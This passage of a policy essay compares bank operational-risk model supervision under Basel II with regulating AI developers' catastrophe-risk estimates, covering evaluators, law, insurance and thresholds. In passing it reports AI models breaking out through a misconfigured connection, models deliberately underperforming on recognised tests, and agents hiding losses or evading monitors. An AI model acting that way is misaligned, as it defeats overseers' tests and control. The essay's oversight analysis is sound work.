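The AMA's short rules left much unspecified, and in June 2011 the Basel Committee published its *Supervisory Guidelines for the Advanced Measurement Approaches* to narrow the differences between banks. American regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) issued their own *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011) the same month. The South African Reserve Bank's *Application Process to Adopt the Advanced Measurement Approach* (2015) turned the Basel guidelines into a form. Each bank rated its compliance with every paragraph, from compliant to non-compliant, explained the rating and kept evidence for inspectors.

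Under the American rules, a bank ran its model alongside the existing capital rules for at least four quarters, so regulators could watch it work before it affected the bank's capital requirement. Regulators wanted the risk unit's staff and reporting lines in place throughout, and they were wary of a unit that reported to an executive whose own department caused operational losses.

People who had not built the model then had to validate it. Under the Committee's guidelines, they could not be subordinate to the unit they were reviewing, and their work plan had to provide for "unlimited access to information". They examined the choice of distributions, the assumed correlations, the data and the software. In their report, they set deadlines for fixing weaknesses and included a procedure for settling disagreements. Outside firms could do this work, but the bank's board remained responsible for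 it. The bank's own employees did much of the testing, and the supervisor reviewed their work. In its 2010 draft of the guidelines, the Committee conceded that banks had trouble finding people who were both skilled and independent.

Regulators paid extra attention to scenarios because they depended on opinion. The American regulators listed "motivational bias" among the dangers, meaning that an expert's stake in the result can distort the estimate. They expected written reasons for each estimate, an independent challenge, and a review of how past workshops had turned out. A bank could use scenarios to raise a modelled figure if it justified the change, but could use them to lower one "only in extremely limited circumstances". The Basel Committee added that a bank shouldn't switch to a lighter-tailed curve just after a large loss.

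Supervisors also enforced the rule that a bank must use its model in daily management, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) calls the "use test". The Committee wanted each bank's board to state how much operational risk it would tolerate, and senior managers' performance reviews to reflect whether they stayed within that limit. A serious weakness in a bank's controls was supposed to prompt a review of its capital estimate.

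Comparing banks revealed differences that examining any one bank would not have shown. Among the 42 AMA banks in the 2008 data collection, scenarios directly contributed 84% of capital at the typical Japanese bank and 33% at the typical North American one, according to the 2010 draft. This was partly because Japanese banks had very few large losses on record. But European banks had roughly as much loss data as North American ones, compared with the rest of the world, and still relied on scenarios for 64% of capital, so some of the variation came from the habits of modellers and regulators.

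Finally, the supervisor could refuse the model, or use the second part of Basel II, on supervisory review, to demand more capital than the model produced. Refusal was a credible threat because the bank could fall back on the Basic Indicator Approach, which set operational-risk capital at 15% of gross income. The typical AMA bank held 10.8%. For a bank with €10 billion of income, losing approval might have raised the requirement from about €1.1 billion to €1.5 billion, a painful increase but not one that would force it to close.

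An AI regulator would need a fallback too. If it can only accept a poor estimate or shut the developer down, it will probably accept the estimate. The fallback could be a deliberately pessimistic default, such as a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. A developer whose estimate failed review would have to adopt the safeguards or pay the premiums required for a 1% risk until it produced an estimate that passed.

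### Who could do this for AI

The next table, extrapolated from the bank rules, lists who could plausibly do each of the supervisor's tasks for AI.

| Task | Who could do it | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the method | A government regulator | The full model, its parameters and its results over a trial period |
| Validate the model | A review team inside the developer, then an outside evaluator | Incident logs, test transcripts, models without safeguards, and the staff who run them |
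| Challenge the scenarios | An expert panel that hears the developer's staff but doesn't include them | Designs of the safeguards and, for weapons, secret information about threats |
| Compare developers | The regulator, or one evaluator that works at all of them | The same tests and questions at every company |
| Check that the developer uses the estimate | Examiners based in the developer's offices | Board papers, records of release decisions, and managers' bonus terms |
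| Demand more safeguards | A government regulator | The examiners' findings without redactions |

Private evaluators could do most of the middle four tasks. The first and last require legal authority, because a developer can ignore a private evaluator's refusal.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive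 findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority. METR's findings still have some value, though, because it publicly disputed the wording of Anthropic's August risk report, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do.

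OpenAI has loosened its terms over the year. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could study the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw text of the model's reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

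Redactions are a particular problem for a probability estimate, because a reader can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the number. METR's practice offers a partial remedy. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In the review, METR tries to indicate where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion. The evaluator of a public estimate could sign a similar statement, published with it, about whether anything removed would have changed the figure, and the regulator would see the whole text.

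The closest AI equivalent to comparing banks is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In this one-month pilot, METR used the same process at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests matter most for comparing developers, because a difference in results means little if the evaluators tested different things.

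### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) explains that the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. It largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers who sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, but a matrix or a word such as "moderate" is enough, and they propose their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can restrict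 or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53, also in force, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to involve any. The law doesn't require them to estimate a probability either, and it gives the state no power to approve a model before release.

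Three proposed federal AI laws were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much as a bank needed approval for its risk model under Basel II. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator with these powers could demand an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but it would still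 need a way to judge whether the estimate was credible.

### Checking a number that events can't check

As the earlier example of the two panels showed, a regulator can learn very little from years without a catastrophe about which estimate is right. But other checks can reveal a bad estimate.

Incident records are the easiest part to inspect. The Basel Committee's guidelines give the example of a bank that fed only losses above €1,000 into its model. It had recorded a thousand small thefts and breakages as a single item with an average cost of €50, so it left them all out of the model, although one theft had cost €1,049. A developer that logs "1,000 minor rule violations by agents" could hide a serious one in the same way. An evaluator can test the logging by staging incidents. If the developer's monitors catch 40 of 50 staged break-ins, and real ones are about as visible, eight recorded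 break-ins probably mean about ten occurred.

Developers may object that a written record of near misses will help people who sue them. Banks objected to recording lawsuits before settlement for the same reason. The Committee replied that the concern "lacks credibility", because many banks already used such information in their models without disclosing confidential details.

The regulator can check the reasoning by rebuilding the estimate with different assumptions. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS described one procedure for comparing a model based on loss records with one based on scenarios. If the scenario result fell inside the first model's confidence interval, the bank used the scenario result. If it fell outside, the bank had to investigate both models. This test works when the interval is narrow. In the earlier break-in example, the interval ran from 0.0006 to 0.06 events a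 year, so two panel estimates could differ a hundredfold and both count as consistent. The American regulators said they would look harder at results near the edge of the interval, but an AI regulator would have to look hard at nearly all results.

The regulator should also keep the previous year's model and run it on the new data. If the old model gives 2% and the developer's improved model gives 0.5%, the whole difference comes from the changes to the model, and the developer has to justify them.

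The regulator can check whether a developer's estimates are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of losing control of a system can't be 0.2% a year if the chance of any catastrophe, including that one, is 0.1%. Similarly, an event with more than 5,000 deaths can't be more likely than one with more than 50. The regulator can also compare the estimates with what the company tells its insurers, investors and board. But consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a developer that divides all its catastrophe probabilities by ten will still pass.

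Checking forecasts of near misses is the closest a regulator can come to testing the estimate against real events. Suppose a developer's model predicts two break-ins by its agents next quarter and seven occur. A Poisson process with a mean of two produces seven or more only 0.45% of the time, so the model almost certainly understates how often break-ins, the first step towards disaster, happen. The regulator could require the developer to multiply its estimated rate of break-ins by 3.5 until it finds the cause. The test doesn't measure how often a break-in leads to mass harm, and a developer under pressure may start to define break-ins more narrowly.

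To compare developers' methods, the regulator could invent an AI system, specify its abilities, safeguards and users, and ask every developer to estimate its risk. If one company's method gives 0.1% for the fictional system and another's gives 1%, a tenfold gap between their estimates for real systems may come from the methods alone. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the methods are accurate, because developers who read the same research can miss the same risks. A regulator that pushed outlying estimates towards the middle might also suppress a warning from the one company that had noticed a risk the others missed.

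The use test would transfer well to AI developers. An examiner could look for a release that the developer delayed, or a safeguard that it bought, because of the estimate. If there are none, the developer probably produces the estimate only to satisfy the regulator. However, tying decisions and bonuses to the estimate gives more people a reason to want it low.

### Compulsory insurance

No reserve can compensate for the largest AI catastrophes, so the estimate has to have consequences before one happens. One proposal is to require developers to buy insurance, whose price would rise with the risk.

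Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes liability rules for AI modelled on those for the American nuclear industry. The developer alone would be liable for harm to outsiders from a critical AI event, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap the liability and require insurance for it. Critical events would include those that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so some near misses would count.

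Insurers in the nuclear industry do more than pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of this cover to the country's nuclear plants, sends specialised engineers to inspect them and shares its recommendations. The plants' owners also have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly. With few past losses to go on, they would have to study how accidents happen, and because they would pool their cover, competitors couldn't free-ride on their research.

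The cap makes the estimate much easier. In the earlier worked example, one kind of incident caused 20 losses a year above $1 million, and the answer depended heavily on the tail index. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful. The table caps each loss at $200 billion.

| | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.0 | ξ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss without a cap | $220 million | infinite | infinite |
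| Average annual loss with the cap | $210 million | $480 million | $1.2 billion |
| 99.9th percentile of the year's total | $6.9 billion | $40 billion | $242 billion |

The capped averages differ by a factor of six, compared with 35 for the percentile. An insurer could handle a sixfold difference by charging for the worst case, and Trout notes that insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty.

But the cap achieves this by excluding the losses that nobody can estimate, which are also the ones people fear most. If a catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, the insurance would cover 4%. Trout proposes separate government fees for uninsurable disasters. The cap is also supposed to be well above what a developer could pay on its own, but since 2024 investors have valued some developers at more than $200 billion. Such a developer might face less liability with the cap than without it, although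 much of its value would probably disappear after a disaster.

Nuclear insurance is a weaker precedent for pricing than for inspection, because a nuclear insurer can learn from decades of experience with similar reactors, while an AI insurer would have to reprice its policies every few months as models changed.

### Release thresholds

Touzet and colleagues outline an option in which the regulator would compare the estimate with a limit before certifying a system for use. The regulator would need to know only whether the risk is above or below the limit. In the earlier example, the two panels' final estimates were 1.67% and 0.196% a year. The system would fail on both estimates if the limit were 0.1% and pass on both if it were 5%. The panels' disagreement would affect the result only if the limit were between their estimates, such as at 1%.

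The regulator also has to choose which point in an uncertain range to compare with the limit. The break-in path had a central estimate of 0.006 events a year and an upper end of 0.06, so it would pass a limit of 0.01 on the central figure but fail on the upper one. The Basel Committee wanted banks' assumptions about correlation to become more conservative as the evidence for them became less reliable, though it did not accept caution as an excuse for a fundamentally bad model. The same principle favours using the upper figure here, which would also reward developers for sharing evidence that narrows the range.

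A hard limit gives developers the wrong incentives. If the limit is 1%, a developer with an estimate of 1.1% has a strong motive to manipulate it down to 0.9%, and one with an estimate of 0.1% has no motive to improve. A limit applied at release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company before then.

### Safety buffers modelled on Basel III

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III, which added buffers that banks build up when credit is growing fast. Mehta proposes something similar for models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated. The controls on a model would be stricter or looser depending on three measurements.

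"Effective compute-at-risk" stands for the damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R,

where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is the share of systems and users it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the highest level seen in the industry. "Cumulative red-team hours" adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of public-interface testing therefore earn no more credit than 200 hours with full access by an equally independent team. An "alignment robustness score" measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

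A model with a high ECAR, little testing or a low robustness score would get tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. The controls would tighten for every major developer when capabilities surged across the industry. A dangerous test result could also tighten them immediately.

Buffers need less precision than insurance or a release threshold, because the regulator only has to rank models by risk and match the controls to the ranking, without defending a specific figure such as 0.1%. But the ranking depends on weights that Mehta calls "illustrative placeholders", and the regulator can't tell from the measurements whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The scale for A is also flawed, because if every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, their scores for A would all stay the same. The measure would then miss part of the industry-wide build-up it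 was designed to detect, although it would still pick up rising training compute.

Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in the United States. The two federal agencies that would run it have no power to make developers report, and a developer could leave when the controls began to slow it down.

### Requirements that don't depend on a probability

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. In banking, for example, Basel III makes banks hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, however low their own models estimate the risk to be.

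A fixed requirement has two advantages for AI. An expert with a stake in the result can't weaken it by skewing an estimate, and it can stop accidents that no panel imagined, such as the misconfigured internet connection behind the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models. If testers had been required to use machines with no physical connection to outside networks, and an inspector had checked before each test, those break-ins could not have happened, whatever probability anyone had given them.

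The obvious objection is that nobody can verify the most valuable requirements, which would concern the AI system's own behaviour. For example, a regulator might require that a model never help anyone make a biological weapon. Ten thousand tests without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or as many as 300,000 failures in a billion similar requests. Mehta also cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests that they recognised as tests. If a regulator insisted on proof of good behaviour, it would in effect ban today's most capable models. Some people would welcome that for the most severe risks, but a ban should be a deliberate decision about whether to have the technology, not a side effect of a safety rule.

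Touzet and colleagues recommend research into AI systems with provable components. Until that research succeeds, regulators can set requirements for what surrounds the model: its network connections, the tools it can use, the security of its weights and the number of people who must approve a risky action. Engineers designed these things, so inspectors can check them. Such requirements would make agents less useful to customers, who pay for agents that can reach the internet and act on their own. The rules could cover most of what happens in a developer's test laboratory, but much less of what happens when an agent has access to a million customers' accounts. The decision to release that agent would still rest largely on the disputed probability of catastrophe.

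## Check the method against the banks' record

Bank supervisors relied on disputed estimates for about a decade. The Basel Committee (March 2016) then proposed replacing the AMA and the simpler options with one formula, and it adopted the final version in December 2017. Most of the reasons the AMA failed aren't peculiar to banks, so its record is relevant to AI.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew it

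The Committee called the modelling of operational risk "unduly complex" and said the AMA had led banks' figures to vary too much and some banks to hold too little capital. In its consultation document, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it attributed the variation partly to the wide range of methods banks used, and concluded that this had eroded confidence in capital ratios. Investors compare banks by this ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its measured risk. If one bank reports 12% and another 10%, the whole difference could come from the curves the banks chose.

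The Committee gave two more reasons in *Finalising Basel III* (2017), its summary of the reforms. Internal models were poor at predicting some losses, such as fines for misconduct. Banks also had an incentive to keep measured risk low, as the studies of trading and lending had found.

The Committee still lets banks use their own models for much of their credit risk, but their total measured risk can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. The Committee was strictest where events are rare. It no longer lets banks use the most flexible credit models for loans to large companies and other banks, and it doubts that anyone can reliably model loans that hardly ever default. By that reasoning, AI catastrophes would be among the events least suited to modeling.

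National authorities have adopted the change at different speeds. ORX, an association of banks that pools loss data, gives implementation dates of January 2025 for the European Union and January 2027 for the United Kingdom in its *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Some banks switched early. The Dutch bank ABN Amro used its model for 97% of its operational risk until three months before it switched entirely to the standardised approach, according to *ABN Amro ditches op risk modelling*.

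The United States is the exception because the AMA is still in its rulebook. Its regulators had gone further than the Committee and made the AMA compulsory for the largest banks. After earlier attempts in 2023 and 2024, they proposed new capital rules on 19 March 2026 that would bring the country closer to the international standard (Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* summarises the package). The AMA stays in place until a final rule replaces it.

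### The formula that took its place

The new formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on its income and averaged over three years. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion gets

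0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 9 = €1.47 billion.

It then multiplies this amount, B, by a factor that depends on its past losses:

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8),

where L is 15 times its average annual loss over the last ten years. If the bank has lost an average of €98 million a year, L equals B, the factor is 1, and the requirement stays at €1.47 billion. One extra loss of €5 billion raises the ten-year average to €598 million, the factor to 1.79 and the requirement to about €2.6 billion. Ten years later, the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls back.

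National supervisors may fix the factor at 1, which removes loss history from the calculation. The EU, the UK and Australia have done so, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use the losses. According to ORX, the PRA, the UK's bank regulator, argued that rare and severe events vary so much that past ones seldom predict the next. It also pointed out that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. Both arguments apply at least as well to AI incidents.

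When the Committee proposed the formula, it expected the effect on capital to be roughly neutral for most banks. Many of those banks had never used the AMA, so this isn't a direct comparison of models with the formula. But it suggests that the Committee objected mainly to how capital was distributed among banks and how hard the figures were to justify, more than to the total.

### How the estimates behaved

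Researchers have weaker evidence on how banks differ in operational risk than in credit risk, because two banks can lend to the same company but no two have the same staff, computers and lawsuits. Allen quotes Sands, Liao and Ma, who compared the operational share of large banks' total measured risk. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon had the highest shares, which makes sense for banks that mostly hold and transfer other people's assets. Many other differences seemed to reflect the methods of banks and national regulators.

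GlobalCapital's opinion article *Just scrap operational risk* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that most banks' figures came out close together because they were guesses made under shared rules, and that all of them were far too low. Supervisors may also have helped to bring the figures together. *Benchmarking Operational Risk Models* (Curti, Ergen and colleagues, 2016), a paper by Federal Reserve researchers, gives examples of the benchmarks that American regulators used to judge whether a bank's AMA capital was reasonable. A bank whose model produced an unusual figure had good reason to adjust it towards the benchmark. If banks often did so, their reported figures varied less than the models' original results.

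The models were also unstable. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014) describes how a single large loss could have no visible effect in one cell of the grid but "blow up" the model in another. Which cell a loss belonged in was often a matter of opinion. For example, when traders at several banks manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, people could classify it as either internal fraud or a bad business practice.

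Adding one very large loss can more than double the estimate. Suppose a modeller fits a simple power law to five years of data with 100 losses above $1 million and finds a tail index of 0.8. The 99.9th percentile of total annual losses is then about $2.8 billion. Adding one loss of $5 billion raises the tail index to 0.88 and the percentile to $5.9 billion.

That loss could have happened at another bank. The ORX database held about 350,000 losses from 65 firms when Ames and colleagues wrote, but ORX removed the description of each loss to protect the bank that had suffered it. A bank that had never helped to set LIBOR could therefore have a LIBOR fine in its data and be unable to identify it and argue for its removal. A bank usually improved its controls after a large loss, and other banks often did too, but their models took in only the loss, so the capital requirement rose.

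Ames and Schuermann worked for a consulting firm, and Scott took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street, one of the two banks with the highest shares of operational risk, so all three had reasons to prefer lower or steadier capital requirements. Their description of the mechanism is still convincing because anyone can reproduce the effect with a few lines of arithmetic.

Pooling didn't provide enough data either. ORX had operated since 2002, so 65 firms could have supplied at most about 780 bank-years by early 2014. Only about one of those years should have had losses above an accurate 99.9th percentile, and the bank that had them would have differed in size from most of the others. Allen also quotes the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. Its members had supplied many of the estimates, but it considered an accurate one impossible and thought that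 "taking such estimates seriously is silly".

The years after the financial crisis were the closest thing to a test of the method. Five American mortgage companies, most of them large banks, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the states. According to Ames and colleagues, financial institutions incurred $31.3 billion in regulatory fines and penalties in 2012 and $43.4 billion in 2013. Outside the United States, operational risk rose from about 9% of banks' measured risk in 2008 to 13% in 2012, so capital requirements increased after many of the losses had begun.

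The Basel Committee concluded that capital requirements had not covered the losses at some banks. Its chart of misconduct fines covers 111 banks over roughly nine years, or about 1,000 bank-years. If every bank had held capital at an accurate 99.9th percentile of annual losses, we would expect losses to exceed the requirement in about one of those bank-years. "Some banks" implies more than one, but that doesn't prove the models were wrong, because the same scandals hit many banks at once, so the bank-years were far from independent, and not all of the banks used the AMA.

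### Was the scatter only a symptom?

Buczak (2026), in *The AMA method*, argues that the Committee mistook a symptom for the disease. On this account, banks' results would have scattered even if nobody had made a modelling error, because the rules demanded something that the data couldn't supply. The argument rests on three properties of models with heavy-tailed losses, which Buczak also checked by simulation:

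1. One enormous loss accounts for most of the total in the worst years.
2. The model therefore needs a much rarer percentile of single losses than the 99.9th percentile of annual totals, as in the earlier worked example.
3. The size of that loss can depend on how many trivial losses the bank records.

The first two follow from the single-loss approximation, and they are enough to produce a lot of scatter. Two identical banks might have losses that follow the middle curve of the earlier worked example, with a tail index of 1, and each might fit the right kind of curve to five years of its own records, about 100 losses. About half the time, chance alone would make their estimates of the 99.9th percentile differ by more than a factor of five. A supervisor who saw the two figures would probably suspect one bank of incompetence or manipulation.

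The third property depends on how the bank fits the curve. Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year that follow a lognormal curve, with a median of €60,000 and a standard deviation of 2 in the logarithms. The single-loss approximation gives a 99.9th percentile of about €300 million. The bank then starts to record another 100 losses a year of around €1,000 each, about €110,000 in total. If it fits one lognormal curve to all the losses, the small ones widen the curve in both directions and the estimate rises to about €510 million. A bank that fits the tail separately above a high threshold avoids this, because that fit leaves out the small losses. The third property is therefore a fault in some banks' models, while the other two affect anyone who estimates such a percentile from heavy-tailed losses.

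Buczak's argument explains the scatter better than it explains the shortage of capital. Chance errors should leave some banks with far too much capital and others with too little. But banks had a motive to correct only the high estimates, and the wave of fines after 2008 had no precedent in their records. Buczak also slightly overstates the problem by calling the framework inconsistent, because the same rules would have worked with thousands of years of stable data.

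Banks' estimates would be more consistent if banks couldn't choose the curve, but they could still be wrong. Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators fix the tail index for everyone and let each bank estimate only the scale of its losses. Buczak (2024) makes a similar suggestion, with a prescribed lognormal curve, in *Bieg wsteczny w rozwoju koncepcji modelowania wartości nieoczekiwanej w sektorze finansowym*, an earlier article in Polish. Buczak cites credit risk, where the Committee prescribed the calculation and banks' models remain in use, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether the credit formula is right about extreme losses. If a regulator fixed the tail index at 1.0 and the true value was 1.2, all the banks would agree on roughly $40 billion when the right answer was $242 billion.

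Ames and colleagues also suggest estimating a less extreme percentile, such as the 95th, and multiplying it by a number that the regulator sets. In the worked example, the estimates at the 95th percentile differ by a factor of about seven across the three tail indices, compared with 35 at the 99.9th. But the correct multiplier is about 23 if the tail index is 0.8 and about 110 if it is 1.2. The regulator would then have to guess the tail index, as the banks had done, although it could use every bank's data and would gain nothing from a low estimate.

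### What outlasted the AMA

In an earlier article, Buczak broadly accepts the case for withdrawing the AMA but regrets its replacement, because a formula based on income has almost nothing to do with how a particular bank might come to harm. Suppose a bank hands its customer service to AI agents that it has barely tested. Its income stays the same, so its capital requirement does too. Once the agents had caused losses, the requirement would rise in Canada but not in the EU. Under the AMA, the bank would have had to reflect the change in its scenarios and control factors before anything went wrong.

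Supervisors can still respond outside the formula. The PRA, for example, prefers to deal with large past losses by setting extra requirements for individual banks, which it considers more flexible. This restores much of the judgement to the process without a single model meant to combine everything.

GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* defends internal credit-risk models by arguing that supervisors could already reject the ones they didn't believe, and learned about a bank's assumptions in doing so. The same defence applies to the AMA. A supervisor who asks why a bank thinks unauthorised trading can't cost more than €1 billion may learn something useful even if the final percentile is worthless.

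Banks also kept their loss databases. Under the new standard, they need ten years of good loss data. They can use as few as five during the transition, but the Basel Committee doesn't expect former AMA banks to need that concession. Large banks must still disclose their annual losses, even in countries where the factor is fixed at 1. It's unclear how much of this record-keeping would exist without the AMA, since Basel II also encouraged some of it under its simpler approaches.

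Scenario analysis is no longer part of the capital formula, but banks now use it for planning. The Committee's 2021 principles on operational resilience, which Allen describes, require banks to plan for "severe but plausible scenarios" such as cyberattacks and natural disasters. American stress tests have also required large banks to project their operational losses in a crisis. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview from 2026, the risk consultant Patrick Naim says banks also use scenarios to assess internally how much capital they need and to plan for disaster recovery. Naim's company sells scenario modelling, so he has an interest in describing it as central, but the official requirements broadly support his account.

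Naim's method starts with something a bank can count. In a scenario about selling unsuitable products, the bank takes the sales from its own books and estimates only what share of the customers would complain and what each complaint would cost. The other interviewee, Nedim Baruh, who runs operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase, says experts used to estimate the whole loss in one step. An AI panel could likewise start with the number of agents that have access to a power company's controls, which somebody can check.

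Baruh also says that scenarios have lost authority. People inside the bank accepted them when regulators required them for capital. Managers are now interested in the results but doubt that they are robust enough for important decisions. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, had hoped instead that risk managers would measure risk more usefully once their figures no longer determined capital at an unrealistic percentile. Both effects are plausible, because people have less reason either to distort an estimate or to pay attention to it when it has no consequences.

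Estimates for less extreme targets have also been hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Operational Risk Stress Testing Models* (Curti, Migueis and Stewart, 2019) used several methods to judge how severe the median American bank's stress projection was. The results ranged from the 90th percentile of operational losses to above the 99th. Depending on the method, the same projection could therefore describe a loss that banks should exceed once in ten years or less than once in a hundred years.

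### Which failings would carry over to AI

The table sorts the banks' problems by how they would probably look for AI. The judgements are extrapolations from the banks' experience.

| Problem at the banks | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too few years of data | **Worse** | Five developers over five years supply 25 developer-years, compared with up to 780 bank-years in the ORX pool |
| Old losses lose their relevance | **Worse** | Models and their uses change within months |
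| The modeller gains from a low figure | **Worse** | Most of the harm falls on outsiders, and more of the estimate is judgement |
| Nobody can test the extreme estimate | **Worse** | The test would be the catastrophe |
| One event can double the estimate | Same | The arithmetic is the same wherever an analyst fits a heavy tail |
| The choice of cell affects the answer | Same | An AI incident can also fit several types |
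| Companies use different methods | Milder | A regulator could prescribe tests and questions for a handful of developers |
| Other companies' losses distort the estimate | Milder | Developers build similar systems, so one company's incident is better evidence about another |
| Loss sizes depend on legal settlements | Milder | Deaths and physical damage don't depend on a prosecutor |

The fourth row is the most serious. In the earlier article, Buczak observes that any real test of a model of extreme losses also threatens the bank's survival. When a bank fails, however, other banks and their supervisors can study what happened and change their models, as they did after Barings. People could do the same after the smaller AI catastrophes, but they might not be able to after the largest.

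AI regulators would also find it harder than the Basel Committee did to replace a bad model with a simple formula. The Committee had long records of what operational failures cost, and it could use a study of the likely effect on real banks to set its percentages. An AI regulator could charge developers according to the computing power they use, but without a record of catastrophes it couldn't tell whether the charge was ten times too high or too low.

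On the other hand, a developer can put an AI agent through the same crisis in a simulated company thousands of times and count how often it hides a loss, which a bank can't do with a trader. The agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the simulation won't show how the outside world would respond. But developers could eventually measure the early steps towards a disaster, such as breaking into a system or evading a monitor, much better than banks ever did for rogue traders.
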